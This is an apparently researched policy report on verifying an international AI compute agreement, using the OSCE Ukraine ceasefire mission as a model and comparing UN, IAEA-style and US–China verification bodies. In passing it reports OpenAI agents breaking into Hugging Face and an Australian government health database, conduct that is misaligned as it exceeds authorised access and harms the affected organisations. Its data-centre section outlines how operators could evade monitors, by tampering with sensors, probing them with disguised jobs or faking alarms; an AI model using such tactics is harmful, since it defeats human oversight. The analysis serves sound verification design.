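| Long-range drones | Several, with a range of 160 kilometres and infrared cameras | Attacks and contract talks stopped flights for over 18 months |
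| Fixed cameras | 24 to 27, on masts about six metres high | Needed a power supply; lasers and spotlights could blind them |
| Acoustic sensors | Two on trial | No clear success by 2020 |
| Satellite images | Available from June 2015, with almost €6 million of support, partly from the EU | Snapshots only |

These instruments came to record most violations, many of them at night, when patrols could not drive. By early November 2017 the mission had counted more than 325,000 violations that year, or over 1,000 a day. If each one had taken a monitor an hour to confirm and attribute, the mission would have needed about 130 monitors doing this eight hours a day.

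The count also depended on how much the mission could see. A mission that doubles its cameras may record twice as much gunfire even if the armies are shooting no more than before, and its count may fall when someone jams its drones. In its June 2019 report, the OSCE recorded more violations than before in the Donetsk region and fewer in Luhansk. A reader couldn't tell whether the fighting had changed without knowing which cameras and drones were working on those days.

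Kemp thinks reporting every burst of small-arms fire is untenable. Verjee and Sticher's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* likewise recommends using technology to focus on important violations, since a count of shots gives little indication of which ones mattered.

### Why the mission did not name the culprits

Verjee and Sticher call the mission's failure to attribute violations a fundamental weakness. They trace it partly to a mandate that was not robust enough and partly to the mission's dependence on the approval of every state concerned, including Russia. To keep that approval, the mission avoided naming the side responsible, even when its staff could have inferred who it was.

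This made it easy for other governments to respond selectively. Western states mostly condemned violations by the Russian-backed separatists, while Russia and its allies emphasised Ukrainian ones. Verjee and Sticher think that criticism from a violator's own supporters would have carried more weight, but it was rare. The mission had few ways to escalate a serious case, and violators faced few consequences, if any.

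Attribution was also technically difficult. A former deputy head of the mission said that acoustic sensors could identify the direction of fire and sometimes its origin. The method works by comparing when a sound reaches different microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if a shot reaches one microphone a second before another, the gun was about 340 metres closer to the first. A few microphones can narrow its position to a small area. A result accurate to within 500 metres is enough to tell which side fired if the two armies are three kilometres apart, but not if they are 300 metres apart.

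It is unclear whether publicly naming violators would have helped the mission in Ukraine. Verjee and Sticher argue that ambiguity encourages cheating, and they want any new mission to have explicit authority to attribute violations publicly. Buchanan and colleagues warn that punishing violations can make the parties defensive and lead them to abandon their commitments. They consider monitoring better suited to building confidence and opening channels of communication. The mission in Ukraine had some local successes of this kind, including temporary breaks in the fighting and support for humanitarian work. Russia might have closed the mission sooner if the monitors had published more accusations.

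As a compromise, monitors could telephone the army responsible first, as the UN did in Nicosia, and publish its name only if the violation continued. They would still need a mandate that allows publication, which the parties have to grant before they know whom it will embarrass. Any form of attribution probably would not have prevented the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, since Russia attacked openly.

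### Attacks on drones and cameras

The mission began flying drones in October 2014. It had turned down an offer of military drones from Germany, France, Italy and Russia, and chosen civilian models under its own control. Giardullo and colleagues report that armed units were soon shooting at or jamming the drones almost twice a week. In 2017 Russian-speaking fighters took a small drone from the monitors at gunpoint.

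The long-range drones were the worst affected. One supplier ended its contract because the risk had become too great. Flights resumed in March 2018 after an interruption of more than 18 months, and in June somebody fired surface-to-air missiles at one of the drones. The mission lost three more between late October 2018 and mid-April 2019. According to a news report that Giardullo and colleagues cite, one of these three drones had just spotted a Russian missile system.

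Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head, called the loss of two long-range drones a direct attack on the OSCE's mandate, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission concerned about attacks on its drones in Donbas*. He concluded that the sides were still unable and unwilling to accept the help they needed. On another occasion, soon after the drones returned to work, military units stopped them flying by "damping" them, presumably with radio jamming (Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE drones damped by military units*).

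The mission's cameras were also targets. In October 2017 it announced that the separatist authorities in Luhansk had used a laser to blind one of them, so it was evidently willing to name a culprit when its own equipment was attacked.

Kemp recommends that any future agreement treat an attack on monitoring equipment as a violation in itself. He also wants the equipment to carry clear markings, lights or radio transponders. These would stop soldiers from shooting at a monitor's drone by mistake, but would also make it easier to target deliberately.

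### Do monitored ceasefires last longer?

Much of the research on this question starts from *Peace Time* (2004), by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna. She compared how long ceasefires between states lasted from 1946 to 1998 and studied the conflicts between Israel and Syria and between India and Pakistan in depth. She found that monitored ceasefires tended to last longer, as Verjee (2025) explains in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*. Fortna proposed that monitoring gives each side more to lose by cheating, reduces its uncertainty about the other, and keeps accidents from escalating.

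In a later book, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Fortna examined ceasefires in civil wars between 1989 and 1999. She estimated that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than half. Many of those peacekeepers, however, were armed troops who did much more than monitor.

Later datasets are much larger. One lists 2,107 ceasefires between 1989 and 2018. About a third of them had formal provisions for monitoring, though some never led to a mission. In 2021 the researchers Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher found the same link between monitoring and duration in civil wars. By 2025 Clayton had identified third-party monitors as the factor most strongly correlated with how long a ceasefire lasted.

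A correlation can arise even if monitoring does nothing, because monitors do not go to conflicts at random. Imagine 100 conflicts in which the parties are tired of fighting and 80% of ceasefires last, and 100 in which they are not and only 20% last. Monitors go to 80 of the easy conflicts and 20 of the hard ones and have no effect on either. Of the 100 monitored ceasefires,

80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 68

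will last, compared with only 32 of the 100 unmonitored ones. Monitoring will seem to have more than doubled the success rate. If monitors went mainly to the hard conflicts instead, the figures would be reversed, and a useless mission would look harmful.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing conflicts that are similar in other respects, such as length and death toll. Fortna found that peacekeepers tended to go to the more difficult civil wars, so selection probably hid some of their effect. That makes her result more convincing, but no dataset can fully measure how much a government wants peace.

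Verjee objects that Fortna treats monitoring as something of a black box. A dataset that records only whether monitors were present can't show whether they helped by publishing reports, calling commanders or simply being there. It therefore offers little guidance on designing a ceasefire mission, and even less on designing one to monitor data centres.

### Can sensors provoke violations?

Aly Verjee advised the mediators in South Sudan's civil war and helped set up the body that oversaw the 2015 peace agreement, which collapsed the next year. He accepts that monitored ceasefires generally last longer, but argues that monitoring can also motivate new violence. His article on sensors, *How Surveillance Motivates New Violence* (*Surveillance & Society*, 2025), is part of his doctoral dissertation at the University of Gothenburg. It identifies four mechanisms by which this happened in the OSCE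 mission.

Sensors create new violations that carry little risk for the violator. A soldier who shoots at a patrol may kill a foreign civilian and cause an international crisis, whereas one who shoots down a drone destroys some equipment. Governments that would not risk an attack on a patrol may therefore tolerate attacks on drones.

Armed groups also have a reason to test what the monitors can see. A commander can fire at a drone or move a gun at night to learn whether the mission notices and how strongly it reacts, then use that knowledge to plan a more serious violation.

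Verjee also finds that technology can devalue older monitoring methods. Once a mission has cameras, a party may dismiss anything that a person saw but no camera recorded. Kemp likewise warns against ranking evidence from instruments above evidence from people.

Finally, a mission's sensors can help the parties fight. Giardullo and colleagues mention a concern that the parties were secretly watching the mission's drone video, which would have given them reconnaissance. They also suggest that Russia was using the conflict to test electronic warfare equipment. The monitors' drones would have given its jamming crews targets to practise on.

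Verjee's evidence for the four mechanisms comes from 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors. They knew the mission well and could describe what happened after a new camera or drone arrived, but they could only guess at the motives of the people who fired. For example, the fighters who shot down the drone that had spotted a missile system may have been testing the mission, hiding the missiles or both.

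The evidence also covers a single mission, and Verjee set out to develop a theory rather than measure an effect. The evidence shows that these mechanisms are plausible and probably operated in Ukraine, but not how much violence they caused. It also doesn't show that sensors made the ceasefire worse overall, because they may have prevented more violations than they provoked. One of the mechanisms is partly true by definition, because a mission's drones can be shot down only if it has drones. A stronger test would compare similar stretches of the front with and without sensors, using a measure of violence that doesn't depend on the sensors, such as hospital records of the wounded.

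### The same mechanisms in a data centre

All four mechanisms could operate in a data centre, though few of the resulting violations would be violent.

Interfering with a sensor would be even easier than shooting down a drone. An operator could unplug a network tap and blame a cleaner, or let dust collect on a camera. Under the rule suggested earlier, chips would stop working if the monitoring signal disappeared, so the operator would lose the use of them. The agreement should also follow Kemp and count deliberate interference as a violation in itself, because otherwise inspectors would have to prove that it had concealed a prohibited run.

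Testing of the monitoring system by the monitored side would probably be the most serious problem. A commander in Ukraine who wanted to know whether a camera worked had to do something in front of it. An engineer could run hundreds of small, legal jobs, each disguised a little differently, and see which ones led to a question from the inspectors. If the government owned a copy of the monitoring device, its engineers could practise in private. Inspectors could make testing harder by also asking about some ordinary jobs at random, so that a question would not reveal what the sensors had detected. They could also keep a few detection methods secret, though both governments would want some assurance that these methods weren't being used to collect sensitive information.

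Human testimony could lose value too. Suppose an engineer reports a secret training run, but the site's power meters and network taps show nothing unusual. The host government would surely cite the readings as proof that she was lying. Since developers have yet to show that these instruments can withstand a determined government's efforts to defeat them, the agreement should let inspectors open an investigation on testimony alone.

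Monitoring could make the parties better at developing AI, depending on what the sensors collect. A power meter would teach a rival very little, but a full copy of a cluster's network traffic might reveal how a developer trains its models. A government that intercepted that traffic would gain more than a Russian officer would from watching a drone's video. The trusted clusters and managed access described earlier are meant to prevent this. But engineers who spend years learning to deceive monitors would also acquire skills they could use on a hidden project.

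### Filtering out false alarms

Sensors that watch hundreds of data centres all day will produce many alarms with innocent causes, such as a faulty meter or an unusual but permitted job. Suppose that an agreement covers 500 data centres and that, on any given day, each honest site has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm. That gives

500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 183

false alarms a year. If there is also one prohibited run a year, and the sensors detect it with 90% probability, the chance that any particular alarm is real is

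0.9 ÷ (183 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%.

Inspectors can improve on this by checking every alarm with a different instrument. Suppose each check confirms 1% of false alarms and 90% of real ones.

| Stage | False alarms remaining per year | Real violations remaining per year | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm from one sensor | 183 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| A second sensor agrees | 1.8 | 0.81 | 31% |
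| Re-running a sample of the work supports both | 0.018 | 0.73 | 98% |

The figures are invented, but they show why an alarm should not count as a finding. But in this example, the two checks together would also wrongly clear about 19% of the real violations that the first sensor detected, so inspectors should keep watching a site even after it passes.

The table is based on the assumption that the instruments fail independently, which might not hold in practice. A faulty software update could make the chips in a hundred data centres behave strangely on the same morning, and every sensor might report it. A nervous official would mistake this for a rival breaking out of the agreement at all its sites at once. Inspectors should test updates on a few machines first, and both governments should know when each update is due.

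### How much proof each response needs

A response is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the violation is real, *B* the benefit of responding if it is, and *C* the harm done by responding if it isn't. The response makes sense when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Pausing ten thousand chips for one day costs $480,000 at the rent of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. If the governments value stopping a prohibited run at $1 billion, the pause is worthwhile whenever *p*, the chance that the alarm is real, is above about 0.05%. An alarm from one sensor has a 0.5% chance of being real, well above that threshold. If all 500 sites were this size, pausing after every false alarm would cost about $88 million a year, which a common fund could repay to the operators.

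A public accusation needs much more evidence because it can do much more harm. Suppose wrongly accusing a government would probably wreck the agreement, a loss of $20 billion, while a correct accusation would bring $1 billion in benefits. An accusation is then worth making only if the probability of a violation is above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. Two sensors that agree would not meet that threshold, but the re-run sample in the example would.

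Courts similarly require proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases, while in many civil cases a claim need only be more likely true than not. An AI agreement with a single standard of proof would require either too little evidence for accusations or too much for precautions.

### Who declares a breach

The responses could be graded as follows.

| Response | Evidence | Who decides | Who is told |
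|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the affected chips for a day | One unexplained alarm | The inspector on duty, or an automatic system | Operator and both governments |
| Visit the site, question staff and re-run some work | Support from a second source, or credible testimony | The inspectors | Operator and both governments |
| Keep the chips shut down and order a correction | A violation is more likely than not | The joint commission, or its neutral chair if the parties disagree | Both governments; the public sees only totals |
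| Name the party responsible | About 95% certainty | Technical experts whose finding neither party can block | Everyone |
| Cut off chip supplies or suspend the agreement | A public finding, followed by a refusal to correct the violation | Governments | Everyone |

This arrangement keeps most cases private but lets the experts say who committed a violation, which the OSCE mission had no authority to do. A joint commission that needed both parties' agreement to name a culprit might never name one. In Colombia the joint teams did find against their own sides, but mostly over small incidents, and the United States and China would have far more at stake.

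The timetable would have to be short. Ten thousand chips can reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days, but observers in Colombia took 18 days to publish a finding about five rebels on motorcycles. The pause therefore has to come before the investigation. A ceasefire commission has no equivalent power to stop an army from firing while it considers the evidence.

Attribution would be easier than in Ukraine in one respect, because the register would identify the chips' owner and location, so inspectors would not have to work out which side of a front line the chips were on. They would still have to establish who had used the chips. It might have been the owner, a customer who rented them through a shell company, a few employees acting without permission, or an intruder who broke in over the network.

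The answer should affect the later responses. A government that discovered a company's secret run, stopped it and handed over the records would deserve different treatment from one that ordered the run. If both faced the same penalty, the first would have a reason to hide what it found.

Inspectors sometimes won't find the culprit. The Americans in the Sinai could not identify who was behind nearly a quarter of the violations they reported. The first few responses in the table should therefore not depend on identifying the culprit. Inspectors can shut down a cluster and seal its records without knowing who ordered the run.

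### When one government acts alone

Both governments would want to see alarms as soon as they occurred and would probably reject a system that hid them. But an official who sees an alarm before it has been checked may act on it immediately. Kemp warns that if Russia and Ukraine monitored a ceasefire without a third party, any violation could lead to accusations and renewed fighting. A government that believed its rival was training a decisive AI system might attack the power supply or network of the rival's data centre.

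An immediate pause would reduce the pressure to act, since a prohibited run makes no progress while its chips are off. Both governments would need to confirm the pause for themselves, for example by reading a power meter they had built together. An officer from each side should also be on duty at all times to explain any alarm, as liaison officers did in Nicosia.

A government that learned how to set off false alarms could use the pause to shut down its rival's data centres, and might find this cheaper than competing. Repaying the rent would not make up for months of lost research. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate the cause of every false alarm, and the agreement should treat deliberately causing one as a violation.

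A pause would also not reassure a government that suspected its rival of having a second, hidden site. That government might start a secret training run of its own to protect itself. The rival's inspectors could then discover a real violation, and the rival might never believe that a false alarm had prompted it.

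## Who would run an AI verification body

Someone has to hire and pay the inspectors who check an alarm, and to decide who reads their reports. The UN does all of this in many ceasefires, but it depends on its member states at every step, and most of all on the five permanent members of the Security Council.

### From a vote to a mission

The UN Security Council creates most missions by adopting a resolution that lists their tasks. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any permanent member can veto it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could stop the Council from sending inspectors to its own data centres or anyone else's.

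Supporters would also have to convince the Council that AI falls within its job of keeping international peace. France made that case on 23 September 2026, when it called the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

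The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can act when a veto blocks the Security Council. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed action in the Council, the Assembly created the force that went to the Sinai. But the Assembly cannot order a state to let anyone in, so Israel could refuse to admit that force. Inspectors sent by the Assembly would need American consent to visit a data centre in Virginia and Chinese consent to visit one in Guizhou.

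The Secretary-General then proposes a budget for the mission, and the Assembly's Fifth Committee, on which all 193 members sit, negotiates it. Each country pays a fixed share. The United States pays 22% of the regular budget and 27% of the peacekeeping budget, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). China pays about 20% of the regular budget.

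The UN has no army of its own, so it asks governments to lend it people and equipment. An AI mission would want to borrow specialists, many of whom work for American or Chinese companies. Equipment would also be a problem. The US government could, without a UN vote, refuse an export licence for the advanced American chips the UN might want for a trusted cluster in China.

Once a mission is working, its head reports to the Secretary-General, who reports to the Council at intervals set by the mandate, and the Council decides what to do. If inspectors found a prohibited training run in the United States or China, their report would go to the Council, where the accused government could veto any sanctions.

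### Short of cash

In 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid their dues, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. On 30 June the General Assembly amended a longstanding rule to ease the shortage, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). The rule had required the UN to return unspent money to its members, even when the money was unspent only because other members had never paid it in. The next day the UN's finance chief still warned that the organization had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

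In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, and China paid $641 million. These payments brought some relief, but in October members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. Business Standard put the American share at over $4 billion. The shortfall has forced cuts to peacekeeping, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). Guterres has proposed a regular budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, 1.2% less than in 2026. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) notes that savings alone will not end the cash crisis.

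An AI inspectorate could not tolerate interruptions like these. If late payments kept inspectors at home for two months, the ten thousand chips in the earlier example could complete two training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each.

The sums involved are small, however. Keeping two inspectors on site at each of 50 data centres would take about 500 people, as estimated earlier. At an assumed $200,000 each, including travel and equipment, they would cost

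500 × $200,000 = $100 million a year.

That is slightly more than the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which Lee and Hedlin put at almost $90 million in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Under the UN's regular shares, the United States and China would together pay $42 million of the verification body's budget. If both withheld their money, the body could afford only 290 inspectors.

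A levy on chips would be a safer source of funding. An annual levy of about $5 on each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would raise $100 million. Governments could collect it from the chips' owners and pay the body a year in advance, so that a political dispute in one country would not immediately leave the body without money. The companies would pay the levy but have no say in who inspected them.

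### What the UN already has

The General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance tries to build agreement between countries. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has published its first report and several shorter briefs, including one on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

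Neither body has inspection powers. The panel can explain to governments what went wrong at Hugging Face, but it has no right to examine OpenAI's records. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, wrote in July that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, and that there is no multilateral arrangement for evaluating training runs.

The two bodies' powers could grow, but probably not soon. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create them, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review them only in 2027 or 2028. He hopes the review might let them start work on norms and principles, which would still be far less than inspections. Any member can propose a new resolution to the Assembly before then. The panel went ahead even though the United States voted against it, because no country has a veto in the Assembly. An inspectorate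 set up over American objections could also start work, but it could not operate in the United States.

Accascina suggests starting with a small evaluation unit built from assets the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Centre. AI companies already let British and American government institutes test their models voluntarily, and he would ask them to give the UN the same access. This could begin without a treaty. But the companies would choose which models to submit, as they do now, so the unit could not rule out the existence of others.

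### Four designs

The table compares a UN body with three alternatives. The last row follows MIRI's draft treaty.

| Design | Who gives the mandate | Who pays | Who supplies the staff | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission or agency | Security Council or General Assembly | All UN members, in fixed shares | Governments lend some; the UN hires others | Secretary-General, then the Council or Assembly |
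| Separate agency like the IAEA | Countries that join its founding treaty | Its members | The agency hires its own | A board of member governments, which can refer a case to the Security Council |
| US–China arrangement | The two governments | Each pays for its own inspectors | The two governments | The two governments |
| Coalition led by the United States and China | The two leaders, then the countries that join | The two leaders | A technical body, alongside American and Chinese inspectors | The technical body and the two leaders |

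### The nuclear agency as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a permanent expert staff, which the UN lacks in AI, and its inspectors visit the plants that handle nuclear material. Accascina points out that in 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union held most of the world's nuclear capability and seemed no more willing to open up than the United States and China do now. The agency still began work in 1957, in his view because both countries had concluded that they were better off seeing each other's activities.

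The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a limited model for an AI verification body because it mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not open their bomb factories to it, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, still let it inspect only the civilian facilities they offer. An AI agency on the same model could inspect Brazil and Japan thoroughly but miss most of the world's largest training runs, because those take place in the United States and China.

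The IAEA also took a long time to gain its present role. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires its non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards, entered into force in 1970, 13 years after the agency opened. AI negotiators could not wait even four years, because if required compute falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, inspectors would by then have to look for clusters 81 times smaller.

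The IAEA's rewards for membership are also worth copying. Wasil and colleagues observe that it helps member countries use nuclear energy peacefully, much as the chemical weapons body supports peaceful chemistry. An AI agency could offer members medical or scientific models, or time on its own chips. That would give a country with no large data centres a reason to join and to report suspicious shipments.

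The IAEA also works in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and proposes something similar for AI. A separate agency could probably arrange this more easily than a UN mission, since Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to anything that treated it as a state.

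### Two governments on their own

Washington and Moscow verified their missile treaties themselves, without a UN mission. The United States and China took a much smaller step after a summit in late September 2026. They agreed to continue talks on advanced AI, which the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. They planned another round for November.

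The planned US-China AI incident channel is for notification, not verification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Each government would have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

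Neither government yet gets the information it would need to send. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The Chinese government has broad power over technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share the work of overseeing them, and no single body specialises in AI safety. An inspector from either country would have trouble finding an office in the other with the authority and knowledge to answer a question.

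IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a structure that could fill some of this gap. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two countries would review each incident together. The proposal builds on existing talks between their armed forces, including those on avoiding accidents at sea. Such talks are closer to the work of the liaison officers in Nicosia than to inspection, but inspectors would need these contacts too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns, however, that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses exposes any discussion of AI safety to suspicions about intent, access and verification.

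A two-country body would be the quickest to set up and would need the fewest people to see secret material. Its main weakness is that it would exclude other countries. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. He would not necessarily have learned of this through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

### A coalition with two leaders

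MIRI's draft treaty is meant to combine the speed of a two-country deal with worldwide membership. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. A technical body under the Director-General would track chips and check how people use them.

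The draft addresses the problem of slow mandates by letting the Director-General change the limits on training, cluster size or research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. UN missions cannot change their own mandates this way. The Director-General's change would last 30 days, after which it would need the Executive Council's approval.

However, the draft also recreates the Security Council's veto. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and all its "proactive" decisions require consensus, so either of its two members could apparently block a challenge inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it takes a three-quarters vote to stop one. Negotiators could adopt that rule, though on a two-member council both members would have to agree to stop an inspection. The draft partly compensates for this veto by letting the United States and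 China run their own verification efforts in parallel.

Countries that joined later would have little influence. The Executive Council could invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they could not vote unless they joined the Council. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. MIRI expects nearly all states to join once the two leaders do, and it is probably right that few could realistically refuse. A government that joined only to keep its access to chips might not search thoroughly for hidden ones.

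### Where governments stood in December 2026

On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot manage these on their own (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He did not propose a particular inspectorate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall to his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke.

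The United States opposes a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States. A government that believes it is ahead has reason to distrust a body in which its rivals could vote to slow it down. The United States prefers to deal directly with China and to work with friendly countries, as it does on AI supply chains with Japan, Britain and Australia through the Pax Silica initiative.

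China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). It also backs two UN initiatives on AI. A report from the World Internet Conference, China's main forum on internet policy, proposes a UN-centred framework for frontier AI risks, and *AI Safety in China #24* says about 40 Chinese and international experts contributed to it.

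None of this shows that China would admit inspectors. Supporting UN talks carries little risk for China while the UN has no right to inspect anything. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, says that officials in Beijing have seen Washington cite national security to justify export controls and fear it will use AI safety in the same way. An account linked to Chinese state media argued before the summit that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

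Smaller countries mostly want to be heard. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She wants governments to buy an AI model only if they can cut it off in an emergency. She also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Guterres said that 111 countries joined a discussion about AI for the first time at July's Global Dialogue, according to allAfrica. As another source of leverage, French president Emmanuel Macron suggested admitting AI companies to a market only if they accept agreed security principles.

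### "We can't verify"

In September, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, told Fox News that Chinese promises, unlike Soviet promises on nuclear weapons in the Cold War, would be impossible to verify. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

Two months later the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve researchers, including Chinese scholars and Western specialists in AI and law. Shih and colleagues think verification could expand what the two countries can agree on. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They think the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing, and more discussion with officials and companies.

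An article in Lawfare describes a possible proof in which one government runs an agreed program on its private data and gives the other only the result. Cryptography lets the second government confirm that the right program ran on the right data, without seeing the data. The Chinese scholar Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, likewise says that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights. So researchers in both countries are working towards similar tools. But such a proof would not show that a government had submitted all its data, and it would not reveal a hidden data centre.

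Sacks is right, for now, about rules on what running chips may compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that research must progress significantly before states could confidently verify rules on large-scale AI development. He is wrong if he means every kind of agreement, because inspectors could already confirm that a declared data centre had shut down, and states could use satellites to check a freeze on large construction projects. The Cold War also supports him less than he thinks, because the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to verify.

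Governments can also change the situation his objection describes. According to Lee and Hedlin, the main US federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. At the price assumed earlier, that is less than the cost of renting ten thousand chips for five weeks. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. If neither government pays for the research, "we can't verify" will still be true in five years.

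### What the UN could contribute

The UN's main advantage is that nearly every country belongs to it. A finding that the United States and China announced together might not convince Brazil or Indonesia, which could suspect the two of protecting each other's companies. The UN can also recruit inspectors from countries that both governments accept, and it has decades of practice in negotiating access and talking to hostile parties. A new agency would have to learn these skills or hire people who already had them.

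The UN has less to offer technically. It has never verified an AI workload, it struggles to pay its bills, and it could not easily guarantee that a company's training code would stay secret. If the United States and China agreed to inspections, they would have little reason to give a UN team the most sensitive work.

A division of labour would suit both sides better. American, Chinese and approved third-country specialists could check the computations, while the UN provided a neutral chair for the joint commission and some of the guards and clerks, and regularly reported in public whether inspections were going ahead. In Colombia, the government and the FARC asked for UN observers and worked alongside them. Since the United States and China would be requesting the mission, only Russia, Britain or France might veto a Security Council mandate. If one of them did, the two governments could invite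 a mission from the General Assembly instead.

The UN could start by sharing information about AI incidents, before anyone agreed to inspections. Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting incidents and sharing information about them. A small UN office could receive the same notices that Washington and Beijing sent each other and warn any other country affected, as Australia was in September. The office would not need access to data centres, but both governments would have to agree to send it the notices.
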